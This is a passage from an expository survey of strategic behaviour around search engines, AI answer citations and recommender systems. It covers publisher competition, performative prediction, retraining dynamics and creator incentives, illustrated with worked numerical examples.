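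The *softmax* rule makes a page's odds fall exponentially with its distance from the query, at a rate the designer chooses. This rule doesn't guarantee that publishers' edits will settle. Madmon and colleagues found an example in which two publishers can keep repeating a cycle of four edits, but every run under the softmax rule settled in their simulations.

Making either rule favour relevant pages more strongly gives publishers more reason to edit. Users get more relevant results, but publishers move further from the pages they wanted to write. Publishers as a group gain nothing from the extra effort, because there is still only one first place. With a steep enough softmax, users did better over the long run than under the probability ranking principle. That principle gives the best results for any fixed set of pages, but it kept driving publishers into retreats. The linear rule can't be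 made as steep, because a can't exceed 1/n. With many competitors, it gives each one very little reason to improve, so it suits small specialist fields best.

### Several queries and varied results

Publishers usually want to rank for more than one query. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) analyses this case for rankers that are *single-peaked*, meaning that a page's score rises as some feature approaches an ideal value and falls beyond it. For example, repeating a query's words may help a page until it starts to look like spam. If publishers know where the peak is, as the paper assumes, they can all aim for it when there is one query, but with several queries an equilibrium may not exist.

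Suppose a page has two adjustable features, such as length and technical detail, and three equally popular queries each have a different ideal combination. On a graph, the three ideals form a triangle, and the page nearest to an ideal wins that query. Wherever one publisher puts its page, it lies off at least one side of the triangle. A rival can start from the same spot and move slightly towards that side, which brings it closer to the ideals at both ends. The rival then wins two of the three queries, but the first publisher can respond in the same way, so neither ever has a safe position. Creators on a personalised feed face a larger version of this problem because they compete for many users with different tastes.

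Some search engines also try to show varied results. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studies ranking functions that combine relevance with variety, which changes what a losing publisher should do. Suppose first place for a query about a drug brings 60 visits, second place 30 and third place 10, and a strong rival holds first place with a page about doses. If the engine ranked by relevance alone, a near-copy of that page might come second. An engine that also rewarded variety would put a page on side effects second and the copy third. A publisher who can't beat the rival would then get 30 visits by writing about side effects, compared with 10 for the copy.

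*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) compares ranking functions of this type by how stable the competition is and how varied the pages are. It assumes that publishers know the ranking function, to separate the function's effects from those of publishers' guesses about it.

### Competing for citations in AI answers

In AI search, publishers compete for citations in an answer that depends on what they write. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models this answer as a blend of what the AI system would say without retrieval and the average of the pages it retrieves. Pages closer to the answer get more of the citations, so publishers want to move towards it, but the model still penalises them for straying from their original pages.

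Suppose three pages sit at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line, the answer is their average, and only the page nearest to the answer gets a citation. The publisher at 0.5 moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The average is now also 0.65, so this page matches the answer and takes the citation from the page at 0.6. The publisher of that page can win it back by moving to 0.675, again halfway between the other two, and the third publisher can then do the same. The moves get smaller, but each one still wins the whole citation. Dekel and colleagues prove that this sequence can go on forever, and that some games with a single winner have no equilibrium.

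The linear rule's guarantee that publishers will settle holds only if the system uses every competing publisher's page in its answer. This might be realistic in a niche with few publishers. But AI search engines usually retrieve only a few of many pages, and an edit that moves a page in or out of this group can change the answer abruptly. In one example with three publishers, where the answer uses only the two pages closest to the question, publishers under the linear rule can repeat a cycle of eight profitable edits forever.

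Simulations with five publishers were more encouraging for the smoother rules. Every run under the linear and softmax rules settled when the answer used all five pages, but fewer did when it used fewer pages. When a single winner took the citation, hardly any runs settled, however many pages the answer used.

Yet the single-winner rule often served users better than the other two. Its answers were usually more relevant to the question, and its citations more relevant to the answer. The main exception was answers that relied entirely on publishers' pages, which were less relevant under the single-winner rule. Madmon and colleagues had also found that ranking strictly by relevance served users better than a gentle softmax but worse than a steeper one. A designer who cares mainly about users may therefore prefer a rule under which publishers never settle on a stable strategy.

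Relevance in these simulations is only the distance between points, so a false page can count as perfectly relevant. A real language model also does more than average its sources. Like most of the work above, the simulations assume that publishers know how the system works and what the others have published, although publishers need to find only a profitable edit, not the best one. Dekel and colleagues suggest that publishers with less information might be more stable.

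### Imitating the winner

Real publishers rarely know the ranking function. *Driving the Herd* (2021) notes that the rankings they see are essentially their only evidence about it, so they copy pages that have ranked highly. Suppose a page that repeats a keyword eight times beats an otherwise identical page that repeats it four times. If the ranker's score rises to a single peak and then falls as repetitions increase, the ideal number must be above four, but it could be six or fifteen. The losing publisher could try twelve but might overshoot, whereas copying the winner's eight at least matches a page that has already won.

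Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, give a theoretical basis for this habit. In their model, publishers don't know where the ranker's peak is and don't assign probabilities to the possibilities. Instead, each tries to limit its worst-case *regret*, which is the gap between what it gets and what it could have got had it known the peak. Copying the previous winner is an equilibrium among such publishers. The models above assume a different kind of rationality, in which publishers know the rule and look for a higher payoff.

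Raifer and colleagues ran controlled ranking competitions in which people edited documents over several rounds. Competitors gradually made their documents more like the previous winners, and the documents became less varied. Such competitions are small, and Kurland and Tennenholtz note that the participants have mostly been students. Archived web pages show signs of the same pattern, although many things besides ranking can make pages more alike. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), researchers have seen imitation in competitions between people, between people and software agents, and between software agents alone.

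Imitation can spread features that didn't help a page win, because publishers who see only the ranking can't tell which features mattered. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that if a page containing fake news reaches the top, other publishers may copy the fake news too. *Driving the Herd* considers how a search engine could use imitation deliberately, by rewarding pages that have a quality it wants to encourage and letting other publishers copy them.

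## What happens when the ranker is retrained on gamed data?

In the last two sections, the ranking rule stayed fixed while agents adapted to it. But designers usually retrain the ranker on data from people who have already adapted to the previous model, and people adapt again to each new model.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this loop. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the data it was meant to predict. Gaming is one way this happens, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can also happen without manipulation. If a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet road, the road jams and the forecast of light traffic is wrong. The theory covers both cases because it uses a *distribution map*, D(θ), instead of modelling individual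 agents. The map gives the distribution of the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use.

### Stable and optimal rules

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on a data point z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

The model affects this number both by making the predictions and by shaping the data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model better fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* notes that optimal models correspond to Stackelberg equilibria, in which the designer commits to a rule, and stable models to ordinary equilibria.

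The search engine from the earlier example shows the difference. It gives weight w to a feature x, and an owner with gaming ability g inflates x by gw. Quality has a variance of 1 across pages and gaming ability has a variance of k. Suppose that human raters now tell the engine the true quality of a sample of pages, and that it refits its weight to them. Inflation adds kw² to the variance of the feature without making it any more closely related to quality, so the best-fitting new weight is

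1/(1 + kw²).

With k = 1 and a starting weight of 1, half the variation in the feature comes from gaming, so the engine cuts the weight to 0.5. Owners then inflate less, the feature becomes more reliable, and the next refit raises the weight to 0.8. The next two refits set it to 0.61 and 0.73, and the swings keep shrinking until the weight settles at 0.682. The error at that weight is 0.318, compared with 0.289 at the best committed weight of 0.590.

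An engineer who tested the better weight, 0.590, on the engine's stored data would reject it, because it has an error of 0.330 on pages that owners have inflated in response to a weight of 0.682. The lower weight does better only after owners have seen it and started to inflate their pages less. A trial on a small share of searches would be misleading in the same way if owners kept writing for the main ranking.

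This makes stability easy to check and optimality hard. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes checking stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new model to that data, and seeing whether the new model does any better. It compares stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to check optimality, the designer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

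The optimal model can be less cautious than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) retell it as a story about loans in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*. Suppose that 70% of one group of applicants and 30% of another would repay if there were no model. The bank forecasts a repayment rate for each group, and the forecast shifts the actual rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%, upward if the forecast is above 50% and downward if it is below. The stable model forecasts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. It is overconfident, but its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because more extreme forecasts make repayment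 easier to predict. Low performative risk therefore improves the bank's accuracy but doesn't necessarily benefit the people it scores. In this example, the weaker group repays less often than it would have without a model.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions. First, the data must not change too much when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce must differ by at most εd. This difference is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Second, the error function must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. Third, the error function must be *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards everywhere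 at a rate of at least γ and has a single lowest point.

Write G(θ) for the model that comes out of retraining on data from D(θ). Then for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

The bound follows from the three conditions. If the models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their training error differ by at most βεd. Because the error has a curvature of at least γ, this difference can move its lowest point by at most βεd/γ.

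If ε is less than γ/β, retraining brings any two models closer together, and every starting point leads to the same stable model. When εβ/γ is one half, for example, ten rounds of retraining cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of more than a thousand.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. One of their examples can be read as a traffic forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. A forecast of 100% produces an empty road, so the retrained model forecasts 0%, which produces a jam. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever, and they are wrong every time. The optimal forecast is 50%, but even that isn't stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice,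 because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on more realistic data by simulating a lender with records of 18,357 people. Borrowers could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly. It also settled in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover, so the theorem's condition can be stricter than a particular problem requires. But the simulation used a formula that changed every borrower's features by the same amount, so it didn't test the unequal gaming that causes the harm in the search engine example.

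Real designers also have only a sample of the data, and the number of samples the theory requires in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. Kabra and Patel, cited by Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, found that retraining can settle far from the optimal model, or not settle at all, under simple and realistic shifts, especially when data are limited.

When retraining fails, the stable model may also be hard to compute by other methods. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that computing it is hard in general as soon as εβ/γ is slightly above 1, even if the error is quadratic and the data respond linearly. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which most researchers expect no fast algorithm. This result concerns the worst case with many parameters. With only one weight, as in the search engine example,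 the stable value is easy to find.

### How far a stable rule can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one can't be too far apart:

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data. If people barely react to the model, ε is small and a stable model is nearly optimal.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful to the designer. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst available model. Their case could describe a news site that chooses how heavily to promote a topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Readers' interest in the topic is 0.75 times its level of promotion. The site's benefit is promotion times interest, minus half the square of promotion.

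If the site treats readers' current interest as fixed, its best level of promotion equals that interest. Starting from full promotion, it therefore cuts promotion to 0.75. Interest falls in response, so the site cuts promotion to 0.56, then to 0.42, and eventually drops the topic. But the site's true net benefit, once readers have responded, is a quarter of the square of promotion. This is largest at full promotion and zero at the stable point, so every round of retraining reduces it. The bound on the distance is uninformative here, because it allows a gap of 1.5 when the whole range is only 1 wide.

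All three of Perdomo and colleagues' conditions hold here, with εβ/γ equal to 0.75. Miller and colleagues prove that if this ratio is below one half, and with a further assumption about how data from different models combine, performative risk is convex. It then has no false low points, so a designer can find the optimum by experimenting with small changes to the model. Between one half and 1, as here, retraining still converges, but it may converge to the wrong model. For some families of problems, performative risk is convex however strongly the data respond.

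### How unequal gaming ability causes cycles

The search engine doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness condition, because the slope of its squared error grows without limit as the feature grows. But its formula for the new weight is simple enough to analyse directly. Near the stable weight w, each refit moves the weight to the other side of w and multiplies its distance from w by 2(1 − w). The distance therefore shrinks only if w is above one half, which requires k to be below 4.

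| Variance of gaming ability (k) | Stable weight | Error at the stable weight | Error at the best committed weight | Retraining from a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.152 | 0.141 | settles quickly |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.289 | settles |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.461 | settles very slowly |
| 9 | 0.404 | 0.596 | 0.556 | swings between 0.873 and 0.127 |

With k = 9, a stable weight still exists, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. The average error over the resulting cycle is 3.0, three times the error from giving every page the same score, so the engine would do better with no ranking. Committing to a weight of 1/3 would cut the error to 0.556.

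An engineer who looked only at the data at each refit might not notice how badly things were going:

1. The weight is 0.873 and owners have inflated heavily. The error is 5.24.
2. The engine refits and lowers the weight to 0.127. On the same pages, the error falls to 0.873.
3. Owners stop bothering to inflate much, and the error falls a little further, to 0.764.
4. The engine refits to these cleaner pages and raises the weight to 0.873. The error falls to 0.127, until owners respond and it jumps back to 5.24.

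Every refit reduces the error on the data available at the time. All the damage comes from the owners' response to the higher weight.

An AI writing tool that tripled every owner's gaming ability would raise k from 1 to 9, and an engine that used to settle under retraining would start to oscillate. A tool that helped novices catch up with experts would instead make retraining steadier.

### Retraining more cautiously

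One remedy is to penalise large weights during training, as engineers commonly do to stop models from fitting noise. Suppose the search engine adds w² to the error it minimises. Its new weight is 1/(2 + kw²). With k = 9 and a starting weight of 1, successive retrainings give weights of 0.09, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.39, and the weight eventually settles at exactly 1/3, the best committed weight.

This works so well only because the penalty happens to suit k = 9. With k = 1, the same penalty gives an error of 0.341, which is worse than retraining with no penalty. The designer still has to know how much owners differ in their ability to game the ranker. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns more generally that a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence may remove the equilibria worth finding.

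Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about penalties. The argument starts from the assumption that outcomes have a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. A video's watch time might equal its quality plus b times the platform's prediction, because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently. If b is 2, predictions for a video of quality 1 run 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing. Hardt penalises the squared size of the predictions by a factor δ, which turns each new prediction into

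(quality + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ).

This converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than the absolute value of b, so a large enough δ works however strong the feedback is. With δ = 3, the prediction for a video of quality 1 settles at 0.5. A video twice as good gets a prediction twice as high, so the platform ranks the videos in the right order even though its predicted watch times are wrong. Without a penalty, the stable model predicts −1 for a video of quality 1 and ranks the best videos last.

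The designer can also measure the feedback. In this example, two successive changes in the prediction are 0.25 and 0.125. Their ratio, one half, equals b/(1 + δ), so b must be 2. This calculation works only if b stays the same between rounds.

The ranking is sure to follow quality only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a feedback strength b of 0.2, while another has a quality of 0.9 and a b of 0.5. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1.25 and 1.8, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's theorem allows for such differences and still guarantees convergence if the penalty is large enough, but the predictions then depend on feedback as well as quality. The theorem also requires the best new prediction to be a linear function of the old one, so it does not cover the search engine. There, gaming makes the feature less reliable, and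 the best new weight falls along a curve rather than a straight line as the old weight rises.

### Several learners at once

Many models may learn from the same population. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, give the example of hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions. In their model, the more heavily the funds rely on a signal, the less well it predicts the price. Each fund's influence might depend on its capital. The funds adjust their models a little each round, at a speed called the learning rate, instead of refitting them completely.

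If the learning rates are low enough for a given amount of influence, the funds' models converge to a stable point, which in this setting is also optimal. But Piliouras and Yu prove that when the models have two features and share any fixed learning rate, they can become chaotic once the funds' total influence is large enough. Formally, *chaos* here means that there are uncountably many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart again.

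In the simulation, each model splits its reliance between two features, and the stable share for one of them is 0.7. With a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, a share that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96. At that learning rate, the share can settle when total influence is below about 8.5. If every fund had an influence of 1, the share could settle with eight funds, but adding a ninth would make the system unstable, even if each fund were as cautious as before.

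Chaos can't happen with the single search engine, because a higher weight today always means a lower weight after the next refit. At worst, the weight swings between two values. Piliouras and Yu also note that their model leaves out an important part of gaming, because its predictions change the outcomes but not the features.

### When one side adapts faster

The cycle at k = 9 assumes that owners adapt fully between refits. If they instead close only half the gap each time between their current inflation and the amount that would suit the new weight, the engine's weights go from 1 to 0.1, 0.27 and 0.40, then settle at the stable value of 0.404. The engine would settle at the same value if it moved only halfway to its new weight at each refit. If owners use software that rewrites their pages as soon as the weight changes, their slow adaptation no longer prevents cycling, and an engine that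 used to settle may begin to cycle even if its refit schedule stays the same.

Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that data depend only on the current model, with no such delays. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) summarises later work that relaxes this assumption. Brown and colleagues let a population's response depend on its own changing state as well as on the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing a model after every small update with releasing it after several, and worked out when each is preferable.

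Zrnic and colleagues, whose spam filter example showed that the slower side leads, also work out what each side gains from leading. In a simple version of their regression example, every agent can raise a feature by up to 2, and the feature would otherwise match quality exactly. If the designer leads, agents raise the feature by the full 2 for any positive weight. The designer's best weight is then 0.2, so agents gain 0.4 points and the squared error is 0.8. If the agents lead, they do better to raise the feature by only 1. The designer then trusts the feature more and gives it a weight of 0.5, which leaves both sides better off, as agents gain 0.5 points and the squared error falls to 0.5.

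In simulations with logistic regression, Zrnic and colleagues find that the advantage disappears when agents can change little or when nearly all of them already belong in the favourable class. The regression example depends on the designer's model having no constant term. All agents raise the feature by the same amount, so a designer who could subtract the average, as the search engine does, would remove the distortion completely.

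Their theory also treats the agents as a single player. When agents lead, they hold back because inflating a feature would cause the designer to lower its weight. A single website among millions doesn't affect a search engine's weights in this way, so it has no reason to hold back, however slowly it adapts.

### Looking ahead and acting together

In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) distinguish between predicting a model's next update and having the power to change it. A job applicant might avoid this year's popular keywords, expecting them to lose value once everyone uses them. The paper calls applicants who respond to the current model level-1 thinkers. Level-2 thinkers respond to the model that would result if everyone else were at level 1, and so on for higher levels.

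Zhu and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those of the convergence theorem, deeper thinking makes retraining converge faster but to the same point. In the search engine example with k = 1, level-2 owners skip every other step, so the weights run 1, 0.8, 0.73 and 0.70, and again settle at 0.682. Owners end up with the same payoff as if nobody had looked ahead, because each can predict the engine's next weight but can't influence it.

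Their result doesn't extend to k = 9, where the conditions fail. Level-2 owners who see a weight of 0.873 expect the engine to cut it to 0.127, so they inflate very little. The engine refits to these barely inflated pages and keeps the weight at 0.873. The swings stop and the error is only 0.127, but this lasts only while owners keep making the same wrong forecast, which real owners would presumably notice.

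Owners can change the weight by acting together. If they all agree not to inflate, the feature equals quality, so the engine raises its weight to 1 and makes no errors. Suppose half the owners are novices (g = 1) and half are experts (g = 3), with effort measured in the same units as the score. Compared with the stable weight of 0.682, a novice with an average page gains 0.70 points from the agreement, and an expert with an average page gains 0.23. But an expert whose page is one point worse than average loses slightly, because the engine now measures quality more accurately. Once the weight is 1, a novice who secretly breaks the agreement gains 0.5 points and an expert gains 1.5, so the agreement is fragile for the same reason as one between two publishers not to pad their pages.

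Zhu and colleagues find that coordinating to steer a model helps agents most when their goals partly overlap with the designer's. If the goals are identical, the agents gain nothing by steering, because selfish choices already serve everyone. If the goals are exactly opposed, steering loses the agents as much as it gains them. As an example of partial overlap, suppose that a platform wants to predict the labels its users report, and the users want its predictions to follow some pattern of their own. If they all report labels that fit the pattern, the platform will learn it, but a user who did this alone would achieve nothing.

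A larger group isn't always more successful. Zhu and colleagues simulated borrowers who misreported one feature to a lender whose goals were directly opposed to theirs. The average member did best when the group was very small, because the lender's model barely changed in response. As the group grew, the model adjusted to the misreporting and the benefit shrank. In another simulation, a group tried to steer the model towards a target. A plan designed for 30% of the population overshot when more people joined.

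Coordination can also make retraining steadier. If a share α of the population sticks to a fixed plan however the model changes, only the rest react to each update. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the factor that bounds how much of the gap remains after each round falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. The group needn't be honest for this to work, as long as its behaviour stays fixed.

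## How do recommender systems, creators and users shape one another?

Recommender systems also retrain on data they helped to produce, and they influence that data more than a search engine does, because a video or social media feed chooses what to show people without a search query. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, around 42 million daily users of X write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. The platform removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, and ranks them mostly by how likely the user is to click, like, reply or keep watching.

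Suppose people using a video app often click on cooking videos. The app shows more of them, and creators who want views make more. Users now see fewer gardening videos, so they rarely click on one, and the next model, trained on those clicks, predicts little interest in gardening. Creators speed up this loop by adapting, but it can also happen if they don't adapt.

### A loop without strategy

Suppose the app has shown two videos ten times each. Viewers clicked on A six times and on B four times, but this was luck. In the long run, they would click on A 50% of the time and on B 55%. The app now shows only A. A's measured click rate will probably settle near 50% without ever falling below 40%, while B's stays at 40% because nobody sees it. More data therefore improve the app's estimate for A but not for B. This is *exposure bias*, meaning that the records cover only what earlier models showed.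 The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes showing items that don't have the highest predicted score.

Users can also contribute to a feedback loop without meaning to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match the values those people said they held (average rank correlation 0.30). But the values the algorithm promoted from among these posts had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

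Replies may explain the mismatch. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues call this a flywheel, but they haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

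### When creators specialise and when they converge

Creators who want their work shown have a reason to anticipate how it will be ranked. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give an example with three users, whose satisfaction with each video runs from 0 to 1. Creator 1 can make either of two videos, and creator 2 can make only one.

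| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creator 1, option A** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Creator 1, option B** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Creator 2** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the system shows each user their favourite video, creator 1 attracts the second and third users with option A but only the third with option B, so creator 1 makes option A. Total satisfaction is then 2.0, when it could have been 2.6. The third user gets a video worth 0.2 because nothing better is available.

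Like publishers who compete for several queries at once, creators may also never settle on what to make, because any video they choose may lose to another. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no recommender system can meet some mild fairness conditions, such as showing a user's favourite video more often than the alternatives, while also always showing something and always having an equilibrium in which each creator sticks to one video.

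The *Shapley mediator* drops the requirement to always show something. It sets each video's probability of being shown to a user by the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing a joint payoff according to what each party adds. With two videos, the weaker one appears with a probability of half its satisfaction score. The stronger one appears with a probability of its own score minus that half, and otherwise the user sees neither. In the example, option A would give creator 1 an expected 0.70 showings and option B 1.60, so creator 1 chooses B, which serves users better. Expected satisfaction rises from 2.0 to about 2.1, if seeing nothing counts as zero. Most of the possible gain is lost because the system often shows a second-best video or none.

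*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies how much creators' choices depend on exploration. In its model, as in many real recommenders, a list of numbers represents each user's tastes, another represents each item, and a score measures how well they match. A softmax rule makes an item's chance of appearing proportional to exp(score/τ), where a higher *temperature* τ means more exploration. Creators are equally skilled and choose only what kind of content to make.

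Suppose half the users care only about comedy and half only about drama, and three creators all make an even mix, which scores 0.71 with everyone. Pure comedy would score 1 with comedy fans and 0 with drama fans. When the softmax temperature τ is 1, a creator who switches to pure comedy gets 40% of the showings to comedy fans and 20% of those to drama fans. That is 30% overall, less than the third the creator had before, so switching isn't worthwhile. When τ is 0.1, the creator gets 90% of the showings to comedy fans and almost none of those to drama fans, or 45% overall, and so gains by switching.

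Hron and colleagues prove that with enough exploration, every creator catering to the average user is close to an equilibrium. With little exploration, creators tend to occupy niches and guard them, or may never settle on what to make. Exploration would have rescued video B, which already existed, but too much of it can discourage people from making niche videos.

They also simulated 10 or 100 creators who adapted to recommenders trained on real film ratings and music-listening data. With τ at 1, the creators crowded together. Men made up 71% of the users in the film data, and more detailed models of users' tastes led creators to cater more heavily to men. The simulation makes the strong assumption that creators know the system and can place their content exactly where they want. But a platform can run it before launching a new algorithm. Ordinary A/B tests measure creators' responses poorly,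 because creators take time to adapt and the platform can't easily give different algorithms to two groups of creators who share an audience.

The model in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) has no exploration, and whether creators specialise depends on production costs. Content that scores *a* with comedy fans and *b* with drama fans costs (*a*² + *b*²)^(β/2), where a higher β makes it harder to excel at everything. A pure comedy that scores 1 costs 1. A film that scores 1 with both groups costs 1.4 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 2.8 if β is 3. When β is above 2, one film that pleases both groups costs more than two separate films, and creators specialise.

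For two equally large groups whose tastes are an angle θ apart, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators specialise once β exceeds

2/(1 − cos θ).

This threshold is 2 for groups with nothing in common and 4 for groups whose tastes are 60 degrees apart. It grows without limit as their tastes converge, and it doesn't depend on the number of creators. When all creators work in a single genre, competition drives profits to zero, but specialists can make a profit because they face less competition in each genre. With any finite number of creators, the equilibrium spreads them over infinitely many mixes of comedy and drama, rather than simply dividing them between the two.

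### What happens to quality

More competition can lower quality. In the simplest version of the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, all users want the same thing, and creators choose their quality at random because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. Suppose quality q costs q² to produce and winning the audience is worth 1. With two creators, the average quality is 0.67, and the better video, which users see, averages 0.80. With five creators, the average falls to 0.33 and the best video averages 0.71, because each creator is less likely to win and so invests less in quality.

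The platform in that model measures quality correctly, but on real platforms clickbait also increases engagement. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse creators who can invest in both clickbait and quality, and find that making clickbait harder to produce can lower the average quality of what users consume. This could happen, for example, if viewers abandon clickbait videos when the content is poor. Creators who use clickbait then need quality to hold their viewers, and when clickbait gets harder to produce they cut back on both. In the search engine example, reducing everyone's ability to game the ranking always made it more accurate, but there the quality of the pages was fixed.

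Immorlica and colleagues also show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. It even produces less engagement than ranking by quality, so a platform that cared only about engagement could still gain from a better measure of quality.

A platform may also recommend poor content deliberately. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns money from advertising and rewards creators with exposure. Exposure encourages creators to produce more, and more content attracts more attention to the platform. The platform's best algorithm therefore shows some videos that viewers would be better off not watching, even though the platform knows exactly how good each one is. This means a weak video in a feed doesn't prove that its creator has gamed the ranking system.

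### Users who train their own feeds

Recommenders generally treat a click or a like as a sign of what a user enjoys. But users may also click, or avoid clicking, to influence what they see next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, each of whom listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in recommendations.

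Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing new. Participants told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, 80% more than the 6.4 rated by those told about listening time. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, apparently sorting through the music quickly to teach the algorithm their taste.

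People who were told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than the group that was told nothing new, although their instructions never mentioned ratings. This is hard to explain if participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People told about listening time also varied more in how long they stayed with each song, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

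The experiment shows an average effect in an artificial setting and doesn't show how many people behave this way. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did so on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts for different moods, and some ignored songs they liked for fear of getting too many similar ones.

The user is trying to get better recommendations, which the platform usually wants to provide, so most of this isn't gaming in the sense used so far. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that it can even help the platform, as long as the algorithm stays the same. It causes problems when the platform uses the data to design a new algorithm. Suppose someone enjoys cat videos but skips them all, because watching one fills the feed with cats. The current feed works well for this person. But an engineer who uses the same records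 to design a more varied feed will conclude that the person dislikes cat videos and leave them out. The paper proves that estimates of a new algorithm's performance can be arbitrarily wrong for this reason. A richer model of its users can make the platform's results worse.

### What engagement ranking selects

Researchers can test whether engagement is a good proxy by asking people about the posts in their own feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each had come from.

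The algorithm selected tweets that were angrier than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24. The political tweets it selected also made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), and they liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

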